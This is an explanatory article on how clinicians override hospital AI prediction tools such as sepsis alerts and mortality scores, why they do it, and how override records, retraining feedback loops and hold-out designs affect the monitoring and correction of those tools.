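To learn whether overrides help patients, researchers would have to vary clinicians' freedom to override. An ethics committee is unlikely to approve a trial in which staff must give antibiotics to everyone the software flags, but some wards could require a bedside visit for every alert while others leave the visit to the nurse's discretion. A Danish trial, reported in *Clinical assessment as a part of an early warning score* (Nielsen, Langkjaer and colleagues, 2022), instead varied whether staff could adjust the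 score itself according to their own assessment of the patient. It took place at several hospitals and randomly assigned whole groups of patients. This design builds the override into the score, since a nurse can raise the score of a patient who looks worse than his readings and lower it for someone whose readings are always abnormal. Harm from downward adjustments can offset the benefit of upward ones in the average outcome, so such a trial also needs to analyze patients separately by the direction of the change.

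### Orders that go ahead unless a doctor cancels them

Hospitals can also vary how much effort an override takes. Courtright, Madden and colleagues (2024) varied it at 11 American hospitals between 2016 and 2018, in *Default palliative care consultation for seriously ill hospitalized patients*. The record system automatically ordered a palliative care consultation for patients aged 65 or over with advanced lung disease, dementia or kidney failure, and the doctor could cancel it. Each hospital began with usual care, in which doctors had to request the consultation, and switched to the automatic order at a random time. The trial didn't test a prognostic tool, because age and diagnosis triggered the order rather than a predicted risk of death, but a hospital could attach the same kind of order to a mortality prediction.

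The main analysis covered 24,065 patients who stayed at least three days. Consultations rose from 16.6 to 43.9 percent of patients and took place about a day earlier. Healthcare Innovation's *Study Describes Benefits of Ordering Palliative Care in EHR by Default* reports that doctors cancelled the order for fewer than 10 percent of the patients who had one. Roughly 46 percent or more therefore had neither a cancelled order nor a consultation. The trial did not require hospitals to hire more palliative care staff, and some patients may have gone home before a consultation could happen. Counting every missing consultation as a refusal would greatly overstate how often doctors overrode the order.

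The automatic order did not change the length of hospital stays, the trial's main outcome. Patients with the automatic order had 40 percent higher odds of leaving hospital with a do-not-resuscitate order and 30 percent higher odds of going to a hospice. Deaths in hospital were similar, at 4.7 percent with the automatic order and 4.2 percent with usual care. After adjustment, the odds of death were slightly lower with the automatic order, though this could be chance. Palliative care is not mainly meant to prolong life, so unchanged mortality does not mean it failed. More do-not-resuscitate orders are a benefit only if they reflect what patients wanted, and the number of orders can't show whether they did.

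The trial gives some idea of what happens when a hospital automatically orders a palliative care consultation that the doctor would not have requested. For patients whose doctor let such an order stand, the consultation shortened the median stay by 9.6 percent, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Study shows that default palliative care consultations for patients increases support*. That estimate deserves caution, because the median stay across all patients was only 0.5 percent shorter. Attributing that entire difference to the extra 27 percent who had a consultation gives a reduction of about 2 percent, so the larger figure must depend on further statistical assumptions.

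A trial that compares default consultation orders with usual care can't show whether doctors are right to cancel an order. A doctor who cancels the order probably wouldn't have requested a consultation under usual care, so the patient would probably get the same care in both arms. The trial is more informative about the much larger number of cases in which a doctor has no strong view or doesn't get round to acting.

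The University of Pennsylvania has designed a trial that would ask doctors for a more explicit decision. Its registry entry, *A Pragmatic Trial of an Active Choice Nudge* (2023), describes a prompt in the medical record at six hospitals for inpatients at high risk of dying within six months. The prompt asks clinicians either to provide palliative care themselves or to consult a specialist. The main outcome is the number of days patients spend out of hospital over the following six months. A doctor who cancelled the automatic order because she planned to have the conversation herself would look the same as one who thought it unnecessary. The new prompt lets the first doctor record her plan.

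## Why clinicians override, in their own accounts

Alert logs rarely show why a clinician rejected or ignored a prediction. Ginestra, Schweickert and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania (2019) surveyed clinicians at a Philadelphia teaching hospital within six hours of each alert from a machine-learning sepsis system. *Warning System Designed to Predict Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock* reports the results from six weeks in November and December 2016, five months after the system went live. The alert fired 362 times for patients outside intensive care. Nurses answered the survey for 180 of the alerts, and prescribers (doctors and advanced practice providers) for 107.

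| Answer within six hours of the alert | Nurses | Prescribers |
|---|---|---|
| Thought the patient had sepsis when the alert fired | 13% | 40% |
| Found something new after responding | 24% | 13% |
| Did not change their view of the risk | 55% | 62% |
| Changed the patient's care | 30% | 9% |
| Found the alert helpful | 42% | 16% |

Prescribers often didn't need the alert because they already suspected sepsis, though the share is unclear. *Clinician Perception of the Effectiveness of an Automated Early Warning System*, an interim report on 247 alerts, found that 38 percent of nurses and 67 percent of prescribers thought the patient had sepsis. That would be about 50 nurses, twice as many as in the larger final sample, so the two reports must have counted the answers differently. In both, prescribers suspected sepsis much more often than nurses did.

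The interim report also found that the share of surveyed prescribers who called the alert helpful rose from 13 percent (11 of 83) at six hours to 33 percent (10 of 30) at 48 hours. The report suggests that prescribers came to accept the prediction as the illness developed. But far fewer people answered the second survey, and those who found the alert helpful may have been more willing to respond again.

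A newer survey was more favourable. *Quantifying Healthcare Provider Perceptions of a Novel Deep Learning Algorithm* (Ramesh, Boussina and colleagues, 2024) reports 114 responses about COMPOSER, the San Diego sepsis model, collected between May and September 2023. Thirty-eight percent of respondents found the alert useful, 39 percent were neutral and 23 percent did not find it useful. Nurses were more likely than prescribers to have suspected sepsis before the alert, the reverse of the Pennsylvania result. The survey took place in emergency departments, where a nurse often sees the patient first.

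Responses also varied with experience. Fourteen percent of San Diego physicians with up to five years' experience said the alert had changed their care of the patient, and none of the more experienced ones did. Ramesh and colleagues think these changes may have contributed substantially to the fall in deaths after COMPOSER's introduction, but at most about eight doctors reported them, which is weak support for that claim.

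### Six reasons, only one of them a clear disagreement

Interviews give more detail about why clinicians override. Between October 2018 and April 2019, Henry, Kornfield and colleagues interviewed 13 physicians and 7 nurses who used TREWS at a 285-bed community hospital (*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, 2022). Between January and April 2019, Sandhu, Lin and colleagues interviewed 7 emergency physicians and 8 rapid response nurses about Sepsis Watch at Duke (*Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, 2020). At Duke, a rapid response nurse elsewhere in the hospital monitors the software, reads the records of high-risk patients and telephones the emergency doctor. Four of the 15 Duke interviewees had helped develop the programme, which may have made the accounts more favourable to it.

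*Desired Characteristics of a Clinical Decision Support System for Early Sepsis Recognition* (2022) reports interviews with six nurses and nine prescribers at the University of Pennsylvania from September 2020 to March 2021. In *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees*, Hijjawi and Ssentongo (2026) instead counted the reasons given in a March 2022 survey of trainee doctors at Penn State's hospital in Hershey. The survey asked about a sepsis alert based on fixed rules. Only 92 of 673 trainees replied, and 67 of them explained why they found the alert or its companion ordering page unhelpful.

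| Reason for the override | Does the clinician disagree with the prediction? |
|---|---|
| The team already knows and is treating the patient | No |
| Something else explains the readings | Yes |
| The patient has agreed limits on treatment | No, only with the action it prompts |
| Earlier alerts were false | She doubts the tool, and may not have considered this patient |
| No time | No |
| Unclear who should act | No |

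Of the 67 trainees at Penn State, 46 complained that the alert fired for patients who were already on treatment for sepsis. They couldn't record this accurately because the only reasons the alert listed were a non-infectious cause, recent surgery, or a plan to write comfort-care or hospice orders. A doctor who was already treating sepsis had to close the alert without answering, open an ordering page she didn't need, or give a false reason. Closing the alert or giving a false reason would be logged as an override, even though she agreed with the alert. About a third of the 67 trainees asked for an "already being treated" option.

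At Duke, an emergency physician said that a call from Sepsis Watch reliably came an hour after any order for blood cultures. The physician had considered infection when ordering them, but hadn't been worried enough to start the full sepsis treatment. A model that learns from clinicians' orders can end up alerting them to a risk they have already considered.

Fifty of the 67 trainees said the alert fired for patients who were clearly not septic. A nurse at Pennsylvania gave the example of a patient whose heart rate reached 120 because he was getting out of bed for the first time in two weeks. At Duke, some false alarms came from flare-ups of chronic lung disease. These clinicians reject the prediction because of something they know about the patient.

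Clinicians may be judging a patient's current condition while the software predicts a later one. Sepsis Watch estimates whether a patient will meet the criteria for sepsis within the next four hours. A Duke nurse complained that doctors declined to treat patients who looked stable, even though the purpose was to act before they became unstable. Johns Hopkins avoided this disagreement by designing TREWS to send alerts only after a sign of organ dysfunction, because clinicians wanted symptoms they could verify. That probably made the alerts easier to accept but reduced the warning time. When asked what would persuade them to act before symptoms appeared, the clinicians suggested evidence from trials, or the experience of dismissing an alert and later seeing the patient develop sepsis.

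A doctor who knows that a dying patient wants only comfort care may agree that the patient has sepsis and still decide not to treat it. Penn State's list allowed for this reason. COMPOSER withholds alerts once staff have started comfort care only or standard sepsis treatment, so its override counts leave out many cases that would appear in another hospital's records.

After many false alarms, staff stop considering each alert on its merits. A physician at the Johns Hopkins hospital recalled that the rule-based alert the hospital used before TREWS prompted doctors to reorder a lactate test whenever they opened a chart, even after they had recorded that the patient did not have sepsis. In Indianapolis Business Journal's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back*, Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center, said that with so many false alarms it was hard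 to tell when an alert was accurate.

An advanced practice provider at Pennsylvania said they often clicked "no suspected sepsis" just to clear the screen while trying to do something else. That click would be logged as a clinical judgment. At Penn State, 36 of the 80 trainees who knew the alert did not know they could silence it for a while by giving a reason, so some of them presumably kept dismissing the same alert.

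Lack of time also affected Duke's telephone calls. Nurses sometimes waited an hour or two to reach a doctor who was busy resuscitating someone, and one physician described every call as "completely disruptive to workflow". Still, physicians said they were more likely to ignore alerts on a screen than a person on the telephone. After the interviews, Duke stopped requiring nurses to call about patients whose doctor had already started treating them or had clearly ruled out sepsis.

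The Duke arrangement also had a nurse who could not see the patient relay the prediction to a doctor who could not see the display. One nurse said of doctors who weren't worried about sepsis, "I don't disagree with them", because they knew the patient and the nurse was looking at a computer. A nurse who privately agrees with the prediction may therefore not press the point, and the record will contain only the doctor's answer. Other nurses waited for more results to reach the record before calling. Some doctors feared a malpractice suit if they declined to treat a patient who later became septic.

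### Hospitalists on mortality scores

For *From Algorithm to Action*, Johnson, Cottingham and colleagues interviewed 25 hospitalists at Indiana University about using mortality scores. They trusted a score more when it matched their own assessment and when they could see why the model had produced it. The hospitalists wanted the score to supplement their judgment, and they preferred repeated estimates to a single one.

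If a doctor believes a score only when it matches her own forecast, the score can't correct that forecast. It may still be useful by prompting her to have a conversation she already knew was due. The hospitalists found these conversations emotionally hard and said that structured scripts for delivering serious news helped. Some overrides of mortality alerts may therefore come from dread of the conversation, which a more accurate model would not relieve.

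Some clinicians wanted explanations, but those interviewed at Johns Hopkins did not think that understanding the model's logic in a particular case would change their decision. This may be because the models predict different things. A doctor can check a sepsis alert at the bedside but not a forecast of death within a month, so she has more reason to ask how the model produced the forecast.

### Staff who feel unable to override

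Some nurses complain that they can't freely override alerts they think are wrong. In June 2023, the Wall Street Journal reported that an alert had flagged one of Beebe's patients for sepsis. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*, which summarises the story, Beebe was sure the alert was wrong and had not accounted for the patient's leukaemia. She said hospital rules required nurses to follow the protocol unless a doctor approved an exception, and that she could be disciplined if she overrode the alert and was wrong. So she drew the patient's blood, although this could expose him to infection and add to his costs.

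Drawing blood may still have been the right decision. Leukaemia can distort the blood counts that suggest sepsis, but it also makes patients prone to dangerous infections, so a test could be worthwhile even if the risk of sepsis was fairly low. The incentive she describes is more troubling. She needed permission to decline the test and risked punishment if she was wrong, but she faced no such risk for following a false alert. A nurse in that position will tend to comply whatever she believes, and the hospital will lose the benefit of what she knows about the patient.

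Adam Hart, the Nevada nurse who refused to give fluids to a woman with a dialysis catheter, faced similar pressure. Scientific American reports that the charge nurse told him to go ahead even after he explained the danger. The hospital would not discuss the case, but a spokesperson said that AI "supports, not supersedes" its staff's judgment.

Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at Kaiser Permanente's hospital in Modesto, California, told the magazine that about half of the alerts from a central monitoring team were false, and that policy required bedside staff to evaluate every one. Most alerts from these tools are false, so half would be a very good rate. But Mitchell also objected that the checks pull nurses away from patients already known to be at high risk. Kaiser found no harm to patients below the alert threshold, but that doesn't show whether the checks harm the high-risk patients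 he had in mind.

Kaiser replied that decisions remain with its care teams and that it tests its tools rigorously and monitors them continuously. This is compatible with Mitchell's account, because a hospital can leave the choice of treatment to clinicians and still require them to stop what they are doing and respond. In its defence, Epic says that studies in clinical settings found that its sepsis model improved outcomes. It also says that the second version performs better. Both points concern the quality of the predictions, but a better model could still be wrong about a patient whose nurse has no authority to say so.

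There is no good measure of how common this pressure is. Advisory Board (2024) reports a nurses' union survey in which 40 percent of nurses at sites with automated predictions said they could not modify the scores to reflect their own judgment. Unions have campaigned against these tools, and Beebe is a union representative. Nurses with grievances may also have been more likely to respond to the survey. The question was about changing scores, and a nurse who can't change a score may still be free to ignore it.

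The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, published Wells and Park's *AI Comes for Nursing* in November 2026. It argues that hospitals often expect nurses to use untested tools with no guidance about who is responsible when a tool makes an error. It cites the union's survey and the Scientific American article for that claim, so it adds little independent evidence. It opens with a fictional composite nurse who can't find anyone able to override the AI system that schedules her shifts, so the story isn't evidence about overriding prognostic tools.

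Several physicians at Johns Hopkins worried that regulators might use AI tools to standardise care even when the clinician disagreed, and that patients would get needless treatment as a result. Some also expected colleagues to stop assessing patients themselves and let the software decide.

Few of these critics want hospitals to abandon prediction. Hagland (2026) interviewed Brad Goettl, chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise, for *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI*. Goettl worries that companies build tools without nurses and then give them to nurses as extra work. But he finds sepsis models exciting because they can link a forgotten wound infection in the patient's history to small changes that a busy nurse might miss, such as a heart rate that climbs from 87 to 92 to 107 over several hours.

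### Where accounts and records conflict

Interviews can reveal reasons that logs have no option to record, but they are a poor guide to how common each reason is. The TREWS interviews included only clinicians who had used the tool for at least six months and agreed to talk about it. People also can't report influences they don't notice. The TREWS logs show more dismissals of true alerts on evening and night shifts, but clinicians at Johns Hopkins are unlikely to give the time of day as a reason for dismissing an alert.

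San Diego has both alert logs and a staff survey for the same tool, COMPOSER. In the logs, nurses dismissed only 5.9 percent of alerts, which *Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems* treats as a sign of remarkable buy-in. But in the survey, which began the month after those logs ended, only 38 percent of staff called the alert useful, with no significant difference between nurses and prescribers. Nurses may answer an alert because the system prompts them to, whatever they think of it. The 5.9 percent also excludes alerts that nurses answered by saying they suspected no infection.

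Clinicians can also act on alerts they doubt. According to Chen's summary of a 2015 survey by Guidi and colleagues, alerts from an earlier sepsis warning system led to clinical action even though clinicians were sceptical and saw no benefit.

Physicians at Johns Hopkins said that an alert might make them consider another diagnosis but would not sway them. In the Imperial College simulation, however, some physicians who rejected a dangerous dose still moved their own prescription towards it, which gives reason to doubt that claim. The Duke physicians' accounts were closer to the simulation's finding, as they said they watched the patient more carefully or ordered tests sooner even when they distrusted a prediction. A log that recorded only whether they accepted the sepsis diagnosis would not show either response.

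## Using override records to monitor and correct the tools

To learn from overrides, a hospital needs to record the details of each alert as well as what the clinician clicked, and link that record to what later happened to the patient.

| What to record | What it helps to separate |
|---|---|
| The score, the threshold and the software version | A change in the model from a change in how staff respond |
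| Who received the alert, who opened it, and when | A dismissal from an alert that nobody saw |
| The response, and what the clinician did next | Rejecting the prediction from declining the action |
| The reason for the override | Disagreement from lack of time |
| Tests, treatments and treatment limits already in place | A wrong alert from a late one |
| Deaths, transfers and diagnoses, with their times | A mistaken dismissal from an illness that began days later |

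To capture upward overrides, the hospital should also record outcomes for patients who never triggered an alert, along with any calls to the response team about them. Singh and colleagues add that the log should capture what the clinician did instead of following the advice, because a rejection alone gives little information about what would have been better. They also say that responding has to take one or two clicks, since even ten seconds per response is too long for a busy clinician.

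The stated reason is the least reliable item in an override record. In *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, which covers two Saudi hospitals, staff gave no reason for 38 percent of the drug alerts they overrode. For another 43 percent they chose "physician approved override", which gives no clinical reason. Few typed a comment, and 68 percent of those who did entered nonsense such as "CCCC".

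Even doctors who give an honest reason for an override may not disagree with the advice. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes a prompt about high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. Doctors overrode it 742 out of 1,243 times. In 88 percent of those overrides, they postponed the decision, saying they would first repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient.

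Comments can still expose faults unrelated to prediction. For *Why do users override alerts?*, researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center had a language model summarize 3,919 comments on eight alerts, more than most committees would read. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* gives examples of what such reviews can find, including two faults that a hospital can fix without retraining a model. One alert prompted doctors to verify a patient's home medications, but it fired when they opened the list before the pharmacists had finished their part. Another, about suicide risk, relied on old diagnoses such as depression rather than the reason for admission.

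### A failing model or a failing response

Suppose a deterioration alert fires 600 times in three months, and the hospital counts a death or a transfer to intensive care within 24 hours as an event. All the numbers here are invented.

| | Alerts | Overridden | Events after overridden alerts | Events after followed alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical ward, days | 200 | 120 | 6 (5%) | 32 of 80 (40%) |
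| Surgical ward, nights | 200 | 120 | 24 (20%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| Kidney unit | 200 | 180 | 4 (2%) | 1 of 20 (5%) |
| Total | 600 | 420 | 34 (8%) | 49 of 180 (27%) |

Overall, events were more than three times as common after followed alerts as after overridden ones, which looks reassuring, but there are two problems that don't show up in the totals. The first is that the model is failing in the kidney unit, where only 5 of 200 alerts came before an event, perhaps because the patients' blood tests are always abnormal. Staff there were mostly right to override. The hospital should retrain the model for these patients, raise their alert threshold, or exclude them, as City of Hope did with recent transplant patients.

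On the surgical ward at night, staff are not responding well to the alerts. The alerts were as accurate as in the daytime, with 40 events compared with 38, but the night staff's overrides were unrelated to the patients' risk, so a better model wouldn't help much. If the log shows that nobody opened most of the 120 alerts, the hospital should look at staffing and at who receives them. If staff opened the alerts and dismissed them within seconds, it should find out why. A hospital that watched only the override rate would have missed this problem, because the ward's rate was 60 percent both day and night. It would have investigated the kidney unit's nurses instead, because their rate was 90 percent.

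Splitting the data by patient group can reveal a problem in a unit that seems to be doing well. Suppose 20 of the 120 daytime overrides involved patients who needed an interpreter, and 4 of these patients had an event, compared with 2 of the other 100. Staff may be missing what these patients can't easily tell them. With only 20 patients, though, the true rate could be anywhere from about 6 to 44 percent. The difference is a good reason to read the 20 records, but it doesn't prove a pattern.

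Treatment may have prevented some events after followed alerts, so the night staff may have chosen better than their 20 percent rate suggests. The rate after overridden alerts is easier to interpret, provided the log confirms that nobody acted. Whether that rate is too high depends on the action the alert is meant to prompt. The earlier example used thresholds of 2 percent for a bedside check and 25 percent for a transfer to intensive care. By those thresholds, even the day staff should have checked on the patients whose alerts they overrode, but the night staff were right not to transfer all of theirs.

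### Five types of override and their repairs

The April 2026 framework by Singh and colleagues gives each cause of an override a name and a different repair. With hospital alerts in place of their chronic-care examples, the five types might look like this:

| Type | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The patient has told the nurse something that isn't in the record | Add that information to the model's inputs |
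| Judgment | An experienced doctor reads the same results differently | Retrain the model on the disagreement |
| Workflow | The doctor agrees but is resuscitating someone else | Leave the override out of the training data and look at staffing |
| Protocol | A ward rule requires a specialist's approval first | Build the rule into the software |
| Capability | A junior doctor has never led a goals-of-care discussion | Support or train the doctor |

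A system that treats every override as evidence against its advice will stop giving correct advice that clinicians find hard to carry out. Singh and colleagues call this suppression bias. They imagine 50 primary care clinicians whose software recommends starting an SGLT2 inhibitor, a drug that lowers the risk of hospitalization for heart failure. Thirty-five of them override the advice because they have never started a patient on the drug and don't trust themselves to do it safely, so the software stops recommending it. Mortality alerts carry the same risk. If hospitalists override them because they dread discussing the prognosis, a model that learns from those overrides will stop flagging dying patients.

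The proposed remedy is to give more weight to clinicians who are skilled in the relevant area. In a simple weighted vote, each of the 15 clinicians who accepted the advice would need more than 2.3 times the weight of each of the 35 who didn't to outvote them. The result therefore depends on how the system measures skill, which is the weakest part of the proposal. The system rates a clinician as capable when the model predicts her choices well. A doctor who often overrides for good reasons, based on information the model lacks, would be hard to predict, so the system would discount those overrides. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the method is circular. They propose rejecting any model whose highest-rated actions are associated with worse patient outcomes, but acknowledge that this check requires careful correction for confounding.

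They describe a second problem, which arises when a system stops giving a piece of advice. Nobody can then override or accept that advice, so no new data can show that dropping it was a mistake. Override rates fall, and the system appears to be working well. A hospital that mutes alerts for some group of patients has the same problem and would need to keep checking what happens to those patients.

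Singh and colleagues work at the company Altitude and developed the framework from a single deployment. They report no test of their predictions, which they say are still being validated. They also claim that a company with a year's head start in collecting overrides has a compounding advantage, and Altitude has a commercial interest in that claim because it collects overrides.

The learning method probably transfers poorly to hospital alerts. Singh and colleagues describe acute alerts as one-off events with little context and no follow-up. They estimate that a chronic-care clinician answers 400 to 600 recommendations a week, many of them about the same patients. The emergency nurses in San Diego each received fewer than two sepsis alerts a month, which is too few to estimate anyone's skill or to infer the type of an override from a clinician's past behaviour. A hospital would therefore have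 to ask clinicians why they overrode an alert and accept that many answers will be poor. The five types are still useful to a committee reviewing a sample of overrides by hand, and the warning about suppression applies to any system that learns from overrides.

### Retraining on outcomes that the alert has changed

Retraining on patient outcomes avoids the problem of interpreting clicks, but the alerts affect those outcomes. Suppose 100 patients have readings that trigger an alert, and 40 of them would deteriorate without it. Staff respond and prevent 30 of the 40 cases, so only 10 percent of such patients deteriorate in the records. A model retrained on these records assigns the readings a lower risk and stops flagging them, and 40 of the next 100 such patients deteriorate without warning.

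A simulation study in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in October 2023, summarized in ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), estimated the size of this effect using data from 130,000 intensive-care admissions. After a single retraining, a model that predicted death lost 9 to 39 percent of its specificity, so it raised more false alarms. When a hospital built a mortality model after it had already been using one for acute kidney injury, the new model lost 8 to 15 percent of its specificity. When the hospital introduced both at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1 to 28 percent. A team that retrains its sepsis model therefore needs to know which other alerts were running at the time. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, the researchers urge health systems to start tracking which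 patients a prediction has affected.

Retraining sometimes helps. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, retraining every six months raised the average AUC over six years from 0.875 to 0.893, and retraining every three months did no better. Staff don't normally use a forecast of admission to prevent the admission, so the forecasts distort the retraining data less.

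The same effect makes a good tool look bad when a hospital merely monitors it. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated a model whose true accuracy never changed. When its alerts raised patients' chance of treatment by 16 percentage points, the observed sensitivity was off by about 40 percent and the observed positive predictive value by about 65 percent. They also derive a correction. If *e* is the drop in the event rate across all patients that the alerts caused, and *a* is the share of patients flagged, then

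true predictive value = observed predictive value + *e* / *a*

In the example above, the alerts prevented 30 events among 1,000 patients, so *e* is 0.03, and *a* is 0.10. The observed value of 10 percent becomes the correct 40 percent. But nobody can observe *e*. Ansari and colleagues estimate *e* from how well the treatment works and how much more often staff gave it once the tool was running. This requires data on everything that influenced both treatment and outcome. Their method also assumes one prediction per patient, so it doesn't fit a sepsis score that updates every 15 minutes.

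Override records help to interpret a fall in accuracy even without this correction. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* that if clinicians follow most of a model's recommendations, falling accuracy may be a sign of success. By the same logic, if clinicians override nearly all the recommendations and do nothing else for the patients, treatment can't explain much of the fall, so the model has probably got worse.

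Retraining a model only on overridden alerts would bias it. Although nobody treated those patients because of the prediction, clinicians chose whom to leave untreated. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) warns that patients who received a score but no treatment are not an adequate substitute for patients without a score. In the TREWS records, 13 percent of dismissed alerts concerned patients with sepsis, compared with 25 percent of all alerts, so a model trained only on dismissed alerts would underestimate the risk by about half.

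Using clinicians' answers as the correct labels would be worse still. The model would learn that the patients in that 13 percent didn't have sepsis. Many of the mistaken dismissals involved severely ill patients, so the model would be least likely to warn about some of the patients in most danger.

### When a bleak forecast makes itself come true

Treatment prompted by an alert makes the prediction look wrong, but a forecast can also look right because clinicians withheld treatment in response to it. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues give an example in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025). A hospital that wants to give less palliative radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and reserves the treatment for patients with the better outlook. But fast-growing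 tumours respond better to radiation, so the hospital withholds radiotherapy from the patients it would have helped.

An invented example shows why monitoring would miss this. A hospital has 100 patients with slow tumours and 100 with fast ones. When everyone gets radiotherapy, 80 patients with slow tumours and 50 with fast ones survive for six months, and the model's AUC is 0.66. After the hospital stops treating fast tumours, only 30 patients with fast tumours survive that long. The AUC rises to 0.75 because the survival rates of the two groups now differ more, so the model appears to have improved even though 20 more patients have died.

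A hospital therefore can't interpret a rise or fall in the AUC without knowing how it treated patients before it used the tool. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that if everyone used to get a treatment and the hospital now withholds it from high-risk patients, a rising AUC means harm. If nobody used to get it and the hospital now gives it to high-risk patients, a falling AUC means benefit. These rules hold in a simple setting with two kinds of patient and a uniform policy beforehand. Few wards resemble that setting, but the rules are enough to show that a hospital can't judge from accuracy alone whether its tool is safe.

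Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove, in the same setting, that a model whose predicted risks match the observed rates both before and after its introduction is useless for treatment decisions. If the rates haven't changed, either treatment stayed the same or the new treatment made no difference to the outcome. Mortality alerts that prompt a goals-of-care discussion are a reasonable exception, because the discussion can help a patient even if the date of death stays the same.

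Retraining a model on patients who were denied treatment because of its forecasts can make those forecasts more pessimistic. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a hypothetical hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10 percent chance of survival. The model estimates a 9 percent chance for stem-cell transplant patients with severe lung failure. These patients are refused ECMO and die, so the next version of the model estimates a 0 percent chance for patients like them. Better ECMO machines might have saved some of them, but the hospital can't learn this from its data because none of them received ECMO.

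When a doctor overrides a bleak forecast and treats the patient anyway, the hospital can see how a patient with that forecast fares with treatment. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests looking at patients who were treated despite a poor prediction, and giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. These patients won't be typical, because doctors presumably persist with those who seem stronger than their scores. But without them, a hospital can't learn what treatment would have done. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* argues that acting on a bleak forecast prevents this learning even when the patient would have died anyway.

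### Silencing doubtful predictions

A hospital could also use past errors to train a second "auditor" model to hide predictions that are likely to be wrong. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, tested this on emergency department records from Nashville and Boston. One model predicted at triage whether a patient would die or need intensive care, and another predicted at discharge whether the patient would return within 30 days. The records contained clinicians' real decisions, but the study simulated their reactions to the software. The simulated clinicians always accepted warnings about patients who were old, had many illnesses or medications, or had a severe complaint. They accepted 20 percent of other warnings and never accepted reassurance.

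| AUC | Clinician alone | Tool alone | Clinician sees all predictions | Doubtful predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, Nashville | 0.772 | 0.868 | 0.796 | 0.773–0.784 |
| Triage, Boston | 0.804 | 0.881 | 0.837 | 0.806–0.811 |
| Discharge, Nashville | 0.905 | 0.814 | 0.814 | 0.905–0.914 |
| Discharge, Boston | 0.927 | 0.829 | 0.821 | 0.885–0.917 |

The ranges cover three versions of the auditor. Discharge was the only stage where hiding predictions worked better than showing them all, and there the clinicians were already more accurate than the tool. Even at discharge, the best result was barely better than the clinicians alone in Nashville, and worse in Boston. On these figures, a hospital whose staff outperform its tool would do about as well with the tool switched off. At triage, where the tool was better than the clinicians, hiding predictions lost most of the tool's benefit.

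The simulation also assumes that a clinician who sees no prediction decides as if the tool didn't exist. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, tested that assumption on 259 clinicians, who made diagnosis and treatment decisions from case files of patients with acute respiratory failure. For diagnoses the model tended to get wrong, clinicians were right 66 percent of the time without AI, 56 percent when they saw its predictions, and 64 percent when the screen instead read "the model defers to you".

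Accuracy recovered, but the pattern of errors changed. Clinicians who saw the message missed 46 percent of the conditions that were present, compared with 39 percent for clinicians who had no AI, a difference that could be due to chance. The 35 percent relative increase in missed treatments was statistically significant. Some clinicians may have taken the message to mean that the condition was absent, although all of them had confirmed beforehand that it didn't mean this. The researchers chose which predictions to hide by checking them against the right answers, so a real auditor would do worse.

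The misunderstanding could be greater with ordinary alerts, because clinicians see no alert whether the score was low or the alert was silenced. COMPOSER's "indeterminate" label at least shows the difference in principle. A hospital that silences alerts also loses the clinician responses that would show whether it silenced the right ones.

### Measuring what an override is worth

None of these records can show what would have happened if the clinician had decided otherwise. To estimate that, a hospital has to randomize something, and the simplest method is to withhold a random share of alerts, as Barnes-Jewish Hospital did in 2013. The patients whose alerts are withheld form a hold-out set, which shows how often flagged patients deteriorate under ordinary care and provides retraining data that the alerts haven't influenced.

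To study overrides as well as alerts, the hospital could ask the nurse how worried she is about a patient before randomly showing or hiding the alert. Among patients she isn't worried about, the hospital could then compare outcomes with the alert hidden and with it shown to see whether a warning improves on her judgment alone. But asking her might prompt her to reassess the patient, which would make the alert seem less useful than it is.

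A health system could also let clinicians dismiss alerts as usual and send a random half of the dismissals to a second reviewer, such as a response-team nurse. If fewer of the reviewed patients die, some of the dismissals were leading to avoidable deaths. If the reviewed patients only get more antibiotics, the dismissals were protecting patients from unnecessary treatment. If a second look lowered mortality among patients with dismissed alerts from 5 percent to 4 percent, the trial would need about 13,500 dismissals to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The five TREWS hospitals recorded more than that in about two years, so a large health system could run the trial. This design is the easiest to defend because it adds care instead of removing it.

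Withholding alerts is harder to justify. In *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) explain that a doctor who has a useful score ought to use it for her current patient, but if every doctor does so, the data for updating the model become distorted and all later patients get worse scores. They compare three ways to choose which patients go without a score. A random sample of patients gives the least biased data but normally involves no consent. Choosing whole hospitals or regions at random lets each doctor treat all her patients alike, but makes care depend on where a patient lives. Asking for volunteers respects patients' choices but yields an unrepresentative group, so the retrained model may work badly for some people. They argue that even volunteers shouldn't be exposed to more than minimal harm.

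Ansari and colleagues add that the objection grows once staff rely on a tool and it becomes part of standard care. This is a reason to test early, before anyone knows whether the alerts help, but most hospitals have already missed that chance. Balcarcel and colleagues describe randomizing whole units to test a model's effect on patients, but they warn that such trials can take years, by which time the model may be out of date.

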